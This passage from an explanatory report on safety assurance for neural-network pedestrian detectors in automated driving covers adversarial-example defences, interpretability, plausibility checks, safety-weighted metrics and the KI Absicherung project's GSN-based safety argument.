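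Engineers need a threat model, an assumption about what an attacker can do, before they choose a defence. Much research assumes the attacker can alter every pixel slightly. Willers and colleagues consider this an unlikely threat to cars, because the attacker would need access to the image data inside the vehicle. They take stickers and other changes to the surroundings more seriously, since one sticker could affect many cars.

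Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020), from Volkswagen and the Technical University of Braunschweig, studied pixel-level adversarial examples in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, with funding from KI Absicherung. They used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns ranging from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. They attacked two segmentation networks, ICNet and FCN, on the 2,975 training images of Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes. In the Fourier transform, the disturbances formed a regular grid for ICNet and a box for FCN. ICNet's grid barely depended on the image or the attack method.

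The grid pattern therefore seemed to come from the network under attack. Kapoor and colleagues tested this by changing how ICNet enlarges and shrinks images internally, and the pattern became weaker with more advanced resizing methods. An attack calculates its disturbance by working backwards through the network's layers, so the layers leave traces in the disturbance.

A Wiener filter, a classic tool for removing noise, can target such traces. For each wave pattern, it multiplies the image's content by

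G = S / (1 + S)

where S is the strength of the clean image divided by the strength of the disturbance. If the image is nine times as strong, G is 0.9 and the pattern passes almost unchanged. If the disturbance is four times as strong as the image, S is 0.25 and the filter keeps only a fifth. In a moving car nobody knows S for the current frame, so Kapoor and colleagues averaged G over the training images and, in one version, over several attacks as well. The finished filter treats every incoming image, and the car does not have to detect an attack first.

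They tested it on the 500 Cityscapes validation images and measured segmentation quality by mean intersection over union, an overlap score. Without an attack, ICNet scored 67.25 per cent and FCN scored 48.48 per cent.

| Defence | Gain on attacked images, ICNet | Gain on attacked images, FCN |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener filter built from several attacks | about 6 points | about 3 points |
| Wiener filter built from one attack | about 8 points | 3.36 points |
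| Non-local means, the best existing rival | 5.8 points | 0.61 points |

The filter lowered the score on clean images by about half a point. The version built from one attack did best, even though it was tested mostly on attacks it had not been designed for, which supports the idea that the attacks share a pattern. Combining the filter with non-local means, a smoothing method, gave the strongest defence overall. The gains are measured from the score under attack, so they do not mean that the networks recovered their normal performance.

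Kapoor and colleagues also tried an attack that took the defence into account, and the filter again did better than the other single methods. Such a test is necessary because, as Willers and colleagues report, researchers quickly broke most published defences, including JPEG compression, which like the filter alters the image before the network processes it. The result is not conclusive, since an attacker who knows the filter could look for disturbances in the wave patterns it lets through. The experiments also covered only changes spread across the image, not local ones such as stickers on a street sign.

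Work on a related filter gives another reason for caution. In *Can object-specific frequency information from labeled data improve a CNN's robustness*, Mertzanis, Tömen and colleagues used labelled images to decide which wave patterns to remove. They found their method hardly better than a low-pass filter, which just removes fine detail. Their filter differs from the Wiener filter, so this does not refute Kapoor and colleagues. But a low-pass filter would have been a useful comparison, and it was not among the five rival defences in the Wiener-filter experiments.

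In 2020 Willers and colleagues saw only two defences with some acceptance among researchers. One is a mathematical method that bounds the damage an attack can do but makes training much longer. The other is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it to answer correctly anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the error on clean images from 5.4 to 17.3 per cent. It also gave little protection against ordinary disturbances, lowering the error on naturally disturbed images only from 29.0 to 27.2 per cent, while with AugMix it was 12.5 per cent.

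### Incomprehensible behaviour

Engineers can read every number in a network and still not know which image features led to a detection. Sämann and colleagues add that nobody can directly check what a network has learned, such as how it represents a typical pedestrian.

Heatmaps give a partial answer by marking the regions of an image that influenced the output. One method covers each small patch of the image in turn, runs the network again and records how far the pedestrian's score falls. If the score drops from 0.92 to 0.90 with the head covered, but to 0.35 with the legs covered, the detector depends on the legs and will probably struggle with people behind parked cars. Sämann and colleagues describe this kind of finding as a reason for experts to inspect heatmaps before release. Other methods are faster because they use the network's internal calculations to estimate how strongly each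 region affects the score.

A possible metric is the share of a heatmap's total weight that lies on the person. If this share is low, the network may be relying on the background. Willers and colleagues also suggest using heatmaps to judge how far to trust a detection, which explains why they paired such methods with unreliable confidence. If pedestrian detections normally depend on heads and torsos, one that depends mostly on pavement deserves less trust, even if its confidence score is high.

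Heatmaps show which part of an image the network responds to, but not which feature of that part. In a dataset where only pedestrians wear yellow, the heatmap would correctly cover the people, and an engineer could not tell whether the network had learned body shape or colour. Covering a patch of the image with a grey square also makes the picture unnatural, and a brittle network may react to the square itself.

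Concept analysis tests whether the network represents a specific thing that people have a word for, such as a head. Engineers collect images with marked heads, record the network's internal values for them, and train a small classifier to recognise heads from those values alone. If the classifier succeeds on new images, the network holds information about heads, but this does not prove that it uses the information to find pedestrians. The method also needs labels for each concept and can only test concepts that somebody has thought of.

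### Insufficient plausibility

A network trained only on images and bounding boxes has no built-in knowledge of physics, so it may report a physically impossible pedestrian if the pixels resemble what it learned. The natural metric is the share of outputs that break a stated rule.

Some rules come from simple geometry. For a camera with focal length f, measured in pixels, a person of height H at distance d appears about h = f · H / d pixels tall. If f is 2,000 and the network draws a box 400 pixels high around a supposed person on the road 20 metres away, that person would have to be 400 × 20 / 2,000 = 4 metres tall. The car can then reject the box or check another sensor. Rejecting the box is risky if it is badly drawn around a real person, so lowering its confidence may be safer. Such a rule can prevent unnecessary braking, but it cannot find a pedestrian the network missed because it applies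 only to boxes the network has drawn.

Schwalbe describes a logical check that can. It uses the rule that a head implies a person:

isHead(p) → isPerson(p), for each position p in the image

The rule is broken only where there is a head but no person. Engineers first use concept analysis to build a head detector from the network's internal values, then compare its output with the network's pedestrian output on new images. The check needs no annotations, so they can run it on large amounts of unlabelled video.

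Suppose a detector misses 100 pedestrians, but the head detector responds to 60 of them. The check flags those 60 and passes the other 40, because it only applies when a head is detected. Both outputs come from the same network, so whatever made it miss the person may often make it miss the head too. The check can also raise false alarms, for example over a face on a poster.

### Feifel's detector based on body parts

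Feifel built concepts into the detector from the start instead of looking for them afterwards, and developed the idea in stages. The thesis refers to KI Absicherung's attempt at a safety argument and uses the project's synthetic dataset, SynPeDS.

The first detector learned four "prototypes", typical internal patterns for pedestrians, without being told what they should represent. It found pedestrians well, but when Feifel looked at the people closest to each prototype, it was hard to tell what distinguished one from another. The next detector therefore used four named concepts: head, torso, arm and leg. For each position in the image, the network produces a list of numbers, v, and compares it with a learned list, c, for each body part:

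distance = ‖v − c‖²

A small distance means the position probably shows that body part. Training pulls positions on real heads towards the head concept and pushes background positions away from it. The detector outputs ordinary boxes and a map of body parts, so an engineer can see whether a box contains a head or legs.

Feifel compared this with a baseline that also outputs boxes and body parts but has no concept vectors. The miss rate in the table is an average over nine confidence thresholds. It covers only clearly visible pedestrians within 24 metres, and a box counts as a false alarm only if it is unrelated to any pedestrian. Overlap measures how closely the predicted body parts match the annotated ones for the same pedestrians.

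| Detector | Training images | Test images | Miss rate | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Synthetic | Synthetic | 2.71% | 90.00% |
| Concept-based | Synthetic | Synthetic | 2.44% | 90.96% |
| Baseline | Synthetic | Real | 11.74% | 47.88% |
| Concept-based | Synthetic | Real | 9.98% | 60.07% |
| Concept-based, adapted | Synthetic, plus real images without labels | Real | 3.09% | 66.72% |
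| Baseline | Real | Real | 0.24% | 74.94% |

On synthetic test images, the two detectors are practically equal. With a different feature-extraction network, the concept-based version was slightly worse, at 3.38 against 3.24 per cent. At a threshold that allows one unrelated box in every ten images, the miss rates were 2.06 per cent for the concept-based detector and 2.26 per cent for the baseline, a difference of about four people among the 2,083 pedestrians of this kind in the test set. If one false alarm of any type per image is allowed, the baseline misses about four fewer. Feifel also used these validation results to choose which stage of each training run to keep, which makes small differences even less informative. The results support the claim that interpretability need not reduce accuracy, but not that it improves detection in general.

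The evidence is better for the step from synthetic to real images. Body-part overlap rose by 12 points without any real training images. Arms and legs look similar enough in both kinds of image for the concepts to transfer. Adaptation with unlabelled real images reduced the miss rate from 9.98 to 3.09 per cent, though labelled real images gave a far lower rate of 0.24 per cent.

Feifel proposes further metrics for how cleanly the network separates body parts from the background. One is the silhouette coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1 and compares distances within a group to distances between groups. It rose from 0.10 for the baseline to 0.29 for the concept-based detector. The strictest version of a measure designed for the thesis rose from −0.19 to 0.91, while a version based on medians gave 0.85 for the concept-based detector. By the thesis's definition, the strictest version should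 never give a higher score than the median version, so these values need clarification before anyone uses them in a safety argument.

A significance test in the thesis is also weaker evidence than it seems. The distances for correctly recognised body parts differed from those for the background, but the detector recognises a body part because its distance is small, so a difference was almost certain.

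The strictest separation score hardly changed when Feifel altered the brightness, contrast or saturation of the images, but fell by 0.11 when the hue changed. This is encouraging for robustness, but the score measures the network's internal order, so engineers would still have to show that the miss rate stays low under the same changes.

### Lack of efficiency

A correct detection can come too late. At 50 km/h a car travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second.

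The metrics are more straightforward than for the other four concerns: processing time per image, images per second, memory, power consumption, and the number of parameters and calculations. The last two are easy to count, but speed also depends on the chip, so engineers have to measure it on the car's own hardware. They should look at the slowest cases as well as the average. If a detector normally takes 40 milliseconds but sometimes takes 200, a car moving at 50 km/h will occasionally travel 2.8 metres before the detector responds.

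Several remedies for the other concerns make this one worse. Kapoor and colleagues say ICNet can process 30 images a second. If a network that fast used Monte Carlo dropout with 20 complete passes, one after another, each image would take two thirds of a second. A car at 50 km/h travels about nine metres in that time. Parallel processing shortens the delay but needs more hardware. AugMix avoids this delay because it adds computation only during training.

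Sämann and colleagues suggest searching automatically for better network designs, which could consider safety metrics as well as accuracy. They also describe the student–teacher approach, in which a large, accurate network processes unlabelled images and a smaller one, which can run in the car, learns to reproduce its output. Developers can use far more images because nobody has to annotate them, but if the teacher misses people at bus stops, the student learns to miss them too.

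A smaller or compressed network may also behave differently from the original on unusual images, even if its average accuracy is the same. Test results on the original's robustness and confidence therefore may not hold for the new network, so engineers have to repeat the tests on the version that will run in the car.

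## Why do standard accuracy metrics count as a safety concern?

The remaining entry on the project's list concerns the scores engineers use to judge a detector. The usual scores give every pedestrian the same weight and treat every video frame as a separate case, so a detector can score well while missing the people closest to the car. Developers use scores to choose between networks, so a badly chosen score can lead them to keep the more dangerous one, even though the score itself doesn't cause a network to miss anyone.

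### What recall and average precision measure

To score a detector, software matches its boxes with the annotated ones. A match usually requires an overlap score (intersection over union) above 0.5. An annotated pedestrian without a match is a false negative, or miss. A detector's box without a match is a false positive. Two ratios summarise the result:

recall = pedestrians found / all annotated pedestrians

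precision = correct boxes / all boxes the detector drew

The miss rate is 1 minus recall. If engineers lower the confidence threshold, the detector draws more boxes, so recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision combines both in one number. The software ranks the boxes by confidence, notes the precision each time it reaches a correct one, adds up these values and divides by the number of annotated pedestrians. Suppose an image shows four people, and the ranked boxes are correct, correct, wrong and correct. The detector never finds the fourth person:

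average precision = (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.69

Mean average precision averages this value over all classes, such as pedestrians, cars and cyclists. The fourth person lowers the score by the same amount whether she is on the crossing ahead or at a bus stop at the far end of the street.

The matching rule also does not account for how the car would react. If a box 70 centimetres wide is 25 centimetres too far to the left, the overlap is only 0.47, and the software records both a miss and a false positive. A car that brakes for anyone in its lane would probably still brake. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an article about work in KI Absicherung, explains that how accurately a detector must locate people depends on the purpose and structure of the overall system.

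### A miss at 500 metres and a miss at 10 metres

Willers and colleagues give the example of an automatic emergency brake in a car travelling at 30 km/h, whose detector misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. Common metrics count this person in the same way as someone directly in front of the car. Assume that the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. Its speed v is 8.33 m/s, so:

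stopping distance = v · 1 s + v² / (2 · 8 m/s²) = 8.3 m + 4.3 m ≈ 13 m

Missing a person 500 metres away is harmless because the car needs a minute to cover that distance, and its detector will process hundreds of further images on the way. At 10 metres, the car can no longer stop in time even if the detector finds the person immediately, but braking would reduce the impact speed to about 24 km/h. To prevent a collision, the detector must find the person before the car is within 13 metres, so a test should also include people somewhat further away.

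Consider an invented test set of 100 pedestrians and two detectors that each miss ten:

| Distance from the car | Pedestrians | Missed by detector A | Missed by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 m | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 20 to 50 m | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Over 50 m | 50 | 8 | 1 |
| **Recall, all pedestrians** | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| **Recall, up to 20 m** | 20 | 100% | 60% |

Willers and colleagues write that standard metrics will "inevitably" make a network look less safe than it is. They do so for detector A, whose misses are mostly harmless at 30 km/h, but they make detector B look much safer than it is. In *EPSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) warn of the second error, where a system with high scores still makes mistakes that could cause severe accidents.

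### Misses in consecutive frames

Recall also does not measure how misses are distributed over time. Suppose ten pedestrians each appear in ten consecutive frames, and the detector misses 10 of these 100 appearances. Recall is 90 per cent whether the detector misses each person once or one person in all ten frames.

Isolated gaps in detection are easier to bridge than long ones, so Willers and colleagues want engineers to analyse errors over time. They do not say how many consecutive misses are too many, but engineers can work out a limit from the stopping distance. At 30 km/h and ten images a second, the car travels 0.83 metres per frame. If it has a clear view of a pedestrian from 20 metres away and needs 13 metres to stop, it can miss the pedestrian in eight consecutive frames and still stop in time, but not in nine. At 50 km/h it needs 26 metres, so it could not stop in time even if it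 detected the pedestrian in the first frame.

### Counting relevant pedestrians and weighting misses

Willers and colleagues accept that no detector will find everyone. They propose that a detector must either find every object relevant to the system's safety or report low confidence, so that the car can rely more on other information. Reporting low confidence only helps if the calibration error is small.

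Another approach gives each miss a weight. Abrecht and colleagues start from the usual definition of risk as exposure times severity, meaning how often something happens and how bad it is. An ordinary test set reflects exposure, because common situations appear in it more often, but engineers have to add severity themselves. If mᵢ is 1 for a missed pedestrian and 0 for a detected one, and wᵢ is the weight:

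weighted miss rate = Σ wᵢ · mᵢ / Σ wᵢ

With weights of 10 for the nearest group in the table, 1 for the middle group and 0 for the furthest, the weighted miss rate is 0.9 per cent for detector A and 35 per cent for detector B. The difference is obvious, but somebody had to choose the weights. A weighted average also allows trade-offs that the requirement to find every relevant pedestrian does not. With these weights, a detector could make up for missing one person close to the car by finding ten more in the middle group.

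Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues propose a single-score metric that accounts for an object's speed, orientation, distance and size, and the damage a collision could cause. The score makes detectors easy to compare, but it still doesn't show which people a detector misses.

Developers can use the same weights in training. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) adds a criticality value for each pedestrian to the training loss. Abrecht and colleagues mention that showing the network more examples of the severe cases is a simpler way to get a similar effect. In both cases, the evaluation needs some independence from the training. If the weights are too low for a group of pedestrians, the network may learn to neglect them, and a test with the same weights would not reveal it.

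### How the project tried to define relevance

According to Gimm and Schicktanz, KI Absicherung's example safety goal covered only "relevant" pedestrians, so the project needed to define relevance. In September 2019 the partners began to discuss their assumptions about the system architecture and the overall driving function, first at a workshop in Garching and then in weekly calls. Nagel reports that at a later workshop, held in Sankt Augustin on 2 and 3 December, they worked out a shared understanding of when a pedestrian counts as relevant.

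Whether a person is relevant to a car depends on the car's sensors, brakes and tasks, so it made sense to discuss the architecture first. But the partners agreed on relevance before they had settled the architecture. Its first concrete version came in the first half of 2020, and a second official version followed a year later.

Fraunhofer gives examples of limits that a project could set: pedestrians 50 to 250 centimetres tall, 3 to 50 metres from the car, and less than 50 per cent hidden. Each limit excludes some people. For example, a toddler standing two metres in front of a parked car is closer than the 3-metre minimum, so another sensor would have to prevent the car from setting off.

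### Combining detection with time to collision

Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues first studied distance alone in *From Evaluation to Verification* (2021). Using the driving simulator CARLA, they found that the overlap between predicted and annotated pedestrians fell linearly with distance, and they proposed a relevance metric that accounts for distance.

A year later, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2022) took movement into account in *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems*. They tested RetinaNet, a widely used detector, on Argoverse 1.1, a dataset of recorded drives. For each encounter between the car and a pedestrian, they calculated the worst-case threat and compared it with what the detector had found. They identified the worst case using reachability analysis, which works out everywhere a person could get to. One of their threat measures was time to collision,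 the time until two road users meet.

The worst case matters for a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. Suppose she stands 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h and two metres to the side of its path. They won't collide if she stays there, but if she steps out at 2 m/s, she is in the car's path after one second and the car arrives after 1.2 seconds. A metric based on her possible movements would count her as critical, while one based on her current movement would not.

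Lyssenko and colleagues report that time to collision, a fairly simple measure, was enough to identify potentially dangerous encounters in which the detector failed. Some failures remained after tracking, so engineers cannot assume that a tracker will correct all the dangerous misses. Two networks with similar scores on standard metrics also differed significantly in the number of critical scenarios, like detectors A and B in the invented example. This is good evidence that the problem occurs with real networks and recorded traffic, although it comes from one dataset.

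### A comparison of 44 detectors

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed figures. The paper appeared online in November 2025, but it has a 2022 copyright notice and KI Absicherung funded the research, so it is part of the project's own work.

Feifel and colleagues criticise the usual benchmark on CityPersons, a set of annotated street images. Most researchers report results for its "reasonable" subset, which contains pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65 per cent visible according to their bounding boxes. Feifel and colleagues show that this rule can exclude a person standing directly in front of the car, and that most of the pedestrians it includes are far away.

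They used pixel-level annotations to sort the pedestrians again. People hidden by objects or by other people went into three occlusion groups. They divided the clearly visible ones into foreground and background according to the distance an emergency brake needs at 30 km/h:

2 m margin + 4 m from rear axle to front + 12 m braking + 4 m during processing = 22 m

A person 1.7 metres tall at this distance is about 190 pixels high in the image, so any pedestrian at least that high counted as foreground. The validation set contained 348 foreground and 1,269 background pedestrians.

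They also distinguished between kinds of false positives. A badly sized or slightly misplaced box around a real person disrupts driving less than a "ghost detection", a box unrelated to any pedestrian. As in Feifel's thesis, the new score covers only clearly visible people near the car and counts only ghost detections as false positives. Like the standard score, it is a geometric mean taken over nine false-positive rates, from one per hundred images to one per image.

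The team trained four types of detector 11 times each. The table shows the average miss rates, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Detector type | Standard score, "reasonable" subset | New score, foreground |
|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% (9.0–9.2) | 1.6% (1.2–2.0) |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% (10.1–10.8) | 2.8% (2.5–3.1) |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% (10.7–11.3) | 2.2% (1.9–2.4) |
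| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% (11.2–12.1) | 1.9% (1.2–2.5) |

The same type of network came first on both scores, so a developer using the standard benchmark would have made the best choice. The order below first place was reversed. If BGC-HRNet-w32 were too slow for the car, a developer relying on the standard score would pick MDLA-UP-34, which did worst on nearby pedestrians. Feifel and colleagues also kept the version of each network with the best standard score, so versions chosen for their foreground score might have done better on it.

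The paper then identifies the confidence threshold at which each detector misses the fewest foreground pedestrians. Even at a threshold of 0.01, which accepts almost any box, 7 of the 44 detectors missed someone. The highest miss rate was 0.29 per cent, or one person in 348. But these low miss rates came with many false alarms. The detector with the fewest still produced 0.48 per image, or roughly one in every two images. Neither the standard score nor the new one predicted the number of false alarms, because both average over many thresholds and give little weight to the range where almost nobody is missed.

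A perfect result on 348 people is also limited evidence. If they were a random sample, a detector that found them all could still have a true miss rate of up to about 0.9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The definition of the foreground also has weaknesses. It uses height in pixels as a substitute for distance, so a child 1.1 metres tall counts as foreground only within about 14 metres. A child half hidden behind a van may not count at any distance, because occluded pedestrians belong to separate groups. Feifel and colleagues expect depth information to improve the grouping.

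### What a component metric assumes about the car

The 22 metres also depend on the speed and the road. The formula assumes a friction coefficient of 0.3, which allows braking at only 2.9 m/s², as on a slippery road. With the simpler formula used earlier and one second of reaction time, the stopping distances are:

| Speed | Dry road (8 m/s²) | Slippery road (2.9 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 13 m | 20 m |
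| 50 km/h | 26 m | 47 m |

A detector that finds everyone within 22 metres may therefore be adequate in a 30 km/h zone but dangerous on a main road.

Which pedestrians are relevant also depends on the planner, the software that chooses the car's path. If the car is about to turn right, people crossing the side street are relevant and those further along the main road are not. Engineers could test whether a pedestrian is relevant by removing them from the planner's input and checking whether the planned path changes. But *SURE-Val* (2023) points out that definitions based on a planner are valid only for that implementation. It also notes that different definitions of relevance lead to different conclusions, and that nobody had reconciled the formal definitions with those based on driving software.

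The relevance of a camera's misses also depends on the other sensors. If a lidar reliably covers the first 15 metres, the camera's misses there matter less than its misses at 30 metres. Abrecht and colleagues assume a fixed system because a new sensor or a different way of combining sensors can change how relevant each component is. Scoring each sensor separately also doesn't measure how well they work together. If a camera and a lidar each miss 5 per cent of pedestrians, both miss the same person in 0.25 per cent of cases if their misses are independent, but in 5 per cent if they fail on the same people.

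Standard metrics are still not preferable, because equal weighting is also an assumption about relevance, and an implausible one. But engineers have to test a definition of relevance before they rely on it. *SURE-Val* found in 2023 that researchers had done little such testing, and that some had only illustrated their definitions with selected scenes. *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection* (2025) compares many criticality metrics on DeepAccident, a dataset of safety-critical scenarios, and proposes combining several of them.

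Engineers can report the miss rate for each range of distance and degree of occlusion alongside any weighted score. If the manufacturer later raises the car's top speed from 30 to 50 km/h, the safety team can look up how often the detector misses people between 13 and 26 metres away. They could not get that rate from a single score calculated for 30 km/h.

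## How did the project use the list in its safety argument?

KI Absicherung's safety engineers worked down from accidents to requirements on the detector, while its machine-learning specialists worked up from the safety concerns to test results. The assurance case had to join the two, so that each claim about the network would rest on evidence that the relevant concerns had been addressed. The partners completed this structure and supplied experimental evidence for parts of it, but they found no general rule for how good a test result has to be.

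### From a hazard to a requirement on the network

Mock calls the approach risk-based. In the diagram Hüger takes from Mock's paper, engineers analyse hazards, set safety goals and break them down into safety requirements. An "evidence strategy" links the requirements to measures and metrics. The safety concerns appear beside this chain as the sources of poor generalisation, which the measures have to reduce.

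The partners broke down the goals using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. Engineers map which component controls which, then look for commands that would be dangerous if missing, wrong or late. According to Nagel, Valeo concentrated on one such "unsafe control action", in which the car does not brake although a pedestrian is inside the zone that is critical at its current speed.

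The safety concerns entered the argument as causes in the "loss scenarios" that Valeo used to link them to requirements. An invented scenario for this unsafe control action would be:

- Causal factor: the training images show few people in fog (unrepresentative data).
- Triggering event: the car drives into fog.
- Consequence: the detector draws no box, and the car does not brake.
- Requirement: the detector must find relevant pedestrians in fog down to a visibility of 100 metres.

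Whether a concern counts as mitigated depends largely on how the requirement is worded. A detector could meet this requirement, so that the concern counts as mitigated, and still fail in thicker fog, where visibility is only 50 metres.

Causal factors could also be "performance limiting factors" from outside the list, so the analysis did not depend entirely on the twelve entries. But the analysis grows quickly, because Schwalbe tells engineers to treat all possible combinations along the chain from concern to error. Twelve concerns and ten triggering events already give 120 pairs, although many would make no sense or would lead to the same requirement.

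Valeo proposed "safety contracts" to keep the argument manageable. One team works out the part of the argument that supports a particular requirement, and everyone else relies on the resulting guarantee without needing the details. The guarantee holds only under stated assumptions, for example that the camera image has a known quality and that a later component compares the detections with lidar. At the end of 2020, the partners were still discussing what a guarantee could mean for a function that is sometimes wrong.

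### A template that starts from the network's weaknesses

The template in *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* begins lower down, with the insufficiencies of the network itself. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Bamberg, reprints the paper and uses its template to look for missing kinds of evidence. The running example is an emergency brake that relies on a network to find pedestrians. The template has three main goals:

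| Goal | What engineers have to show |
|---|---|
| Performance | The network does well overall and on every safety-critical group, for example by age, occlusion or weather |
| Internal logic | The network represents the relevant features, such as body parts, and draws the right conclusions from them |
| Stability | Small changes to the image, such as noise or dirt on the sensor, do not upset the result |

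The goals for logic and stability address an assumption that testers make without noticing: a detector that finds a pedestrian in one image will also find her in a similar one, even if a distant traffic light has changed colour. Nothing in the network ensures this, and a network might even have learned to predict a pedestrian below every traffic light. The template turns the assumption into claims that need their own evidence, which is its main advantage over an analysis that only specifies outputs.

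The template also requires evidence from development, from safeguards in the rest of the system, and from verification and validation. The reason given is that tests cannot cover enough of the possible images, and good development practice cannot make up for this because the industry has little field experience with such networks. The paper leaves the assessment of particular methods and of system redundancy to future work.

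The 2020 template treats stability as a goal in its own right, while the project's final argument treats brittleness as one possible cause of the car failing to brake. Under the final argument, engineers can give less attention to instability that could never hurt anyone, but they first have to find out which kinds could. The template avoids that difficult judgement, but its goal doesn't specify how much stability is enough.

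### Evidence workstreams

The partners needed a way to get experimental results into this structure. They began in March 2020 with one pilot case, in which pixels outside a person's bounding box influence the classification and may cause an error. They followed one path from the overall safety goal down to a metric for detecting this error. That June they started workshops on individual methods. A safety engineer assigned to the method, called a "safety buddy", worked out with its developers what the method could contribute and drew a GSN graph for it.

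In the first half of 2021 the partners reviewed these workshops and changed the format. Each of the new "evidence workstreams" examined several methods with something in common, such as the safety concern they address. A workshop on one method tends to produce an argument for that method, whereas participants who examine several methods for the same concern can compare them and notice what none of them covers.

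Hüger's slides show three roles in a workstream: the method developer, the safety buddy and a "test buddy". Together they produce a metric, a test strategy and a "mini-GSN", a small argument that can later become part of the large one. The project's fuller version of the process adds a data engineer and works as follows:

1. The developers and the safety engineer keep a catalogue of measures and decide which to try first for each weakness.
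2. The test engineer designs a test of effectiveness. The developer and the safety engineer choose the metric, and the data engineer checks whether there are enough data for a statistically meaningful result.
3. The developer implements the measure and runs the test.
4. If the measure works well enough, the safety engineer uses the result as evidence. If not, the team combines it with other measures or picks a new one from the catalogue.

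Designing the test before anyone has seen the results makes it harder to choose a metric that favours the method. Step 3 is the weak point because the developers test their own method. The safety engineer checks the results, but a repeat of the test by someone with no stake in the method would be stronger evidence.

Another workstream dealt with unreliable confidence. When Valeo planned how to include Local Uncertainty Realism, one method for this concern, in the safety argument, it separated the question of whether the network's confidence is well calibrated from the question of whether the car uses that confidence safely. Good calibration would help little if the car ignored low confidence or braked hard at every doubtful detection. The separation also connects the concern to conventional safety analysis, in which engineers trace an error from one component to the next.

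### Brittleness, from claim to evidence

Nagel describes the workstream "Brittleness of DNNs" in the most detail, because Valeo provided the workstream's safety buddy. In the first half of 2022, Valeo held four workshops with the developers of the relevant methods and drew two GSN graphs.

In the development graph, the project argues that the engineers made the network more robust while building it. The graph covers two methods, AugMix from Volkswagen and adversarial training from the research centre FZI. The project argues separately that each method increases overall robustness and has negligible side effects. The claim about side effects needs particular care for adversarial training, which can make a network perform worse on clean images. Separate arguments also do not show what happens when engineers apply both methods to the same network.

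The assessment graph argues about a finished network, regardless of how engineers built it. Valeo had noticed that arguments about different disturbances look very much alike, and had written a pattern, a general argument with blanks to fill in. For random noise, the path from claim to evidence is roughly this:

1. Claim: the detector is robust to random noise.
2. Disturbance model: a description of the noise, which software uses to add it to clean images.
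3. Data: the resulting images are suitable for this particular test.
4. Comparison: engineers measure the detector's performance on the clean images and on the disturbed ones.
5. Evidence: the results, together with a judgement of whether the network is robust enough.

The team filled in the pattern three times, using test tools from different partners:

| Disturbance | Test tool |
|---|---|
| Sun and brightness | Merantix Testing Framework |
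| Random noise | Opel Distorted Images Assessment |
| Local motion blur | Neurocat Corruption Framework |

The project compared an ordinary network to one trained with AugMix and used what it learned to improve the pattern. Nagel's account of the comparison gives no scores, so readers cannot judge how much AugMix helped the project's own detector.

A claim that a detector is robust to noise needs a minimum for performance on noisy images as well as a limit on how far performance drops from clean ones. Suppose one detector finds 92 per cent of pedestrians in clean images and 80 per cent in noisy ones, while another finds 60 and 58 per cent. The second loses less to noise but misses more than twice as many pedestrians in noisy images.

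The argument also depends heavily on the disturbance model. If real sensor noise differs from the noise the software adds, a good result is weak evidence of performance on the road. The three disturbances also cover only a small part of the problem. Valeo designed the pattern for weather and adversarial attacks too, but these three instances do not include fog, snow or stickers on a street sign.

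### A reusable argument about representative data

The pattern that Valeo developed from its argument about training data can support a claim that a training, validation or test dataset is representative. For each dimension of the domain, such as light or clothing, the pattern requires basic coverage up to a defined threshold and a suitable balance between common and rare variants.

These two demands can conflict. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 pedestrians and wheelchair users make up 0.1 per cent of people on the street. A proportional dataset would include 10 wheelchair users. If engineers set the threshold at 200, wheelchair users make up 2 per cent of the dataset, twenty times their real share. That may be sensible for safety, but the engineers have to justify the 200, and the pattern only marks where that justification belongs.

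The pattern covers the dimensions one at a time, so it can miss combinations such as rainy nights. With five dimensions of four values each, 2,000 images can be enough to show each value 500 times, but showing each of the 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations 500 times would take 512,000 images. A reviewer should therefore ask which combinations are dangerous enough to need their own coverage claim.

### Combining evidence with Dempster–Shafer theory

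A GSN graph shows which evidence supports a claim, but not how strongly. Valeo and other partners looked at two mathematical ways to express that strength, Bayesian belief networks and Dempster–Shafer theory. Valeo developed a concept based on Dempster–Shafer theory because it describes the support for a claim with an interval instead of a single probability. The width of the interval shows how much uncertainty remains given the evidence.

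For a claim such as "the detector is robust to noise", an expert divides a total of 1 into three "masses": for the claim, against it, and undecided. Belief is the mass for the claim. Plausibility is belief plus the undecided mass, which is the support the claim would have if all the open questions turned out well. A single probability of 0.5 could mean that many tests gave mixed results or that nobody has tested anything, but the masses would be quite different in the two cases.

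Valeo's method has three steps:

1. Experts judge the sub-goals, and the team converts their judgements into masses.
2. A calculation combines these into masses for the top goal.
3. The team translates the result into a statement on whether to accept or reject the top goal, and how certain this is.

Valeo first tried it in late 2021 on a simplified argument with two kinds of disturbance, each tested on two datasets. The following example has a similar structure, with invented numbers and standard rules of combination:

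| Evidence | For | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, dataset A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noise, dataset B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Noise, A and B combined** | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Blur | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| **Robust to both noise and blur** | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Datasets A and B concern the same claim, so Dempster's rule applies. It multiplies the masses, discards the share K in which the two contradict each other, and scales up the rest:

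K = 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.20

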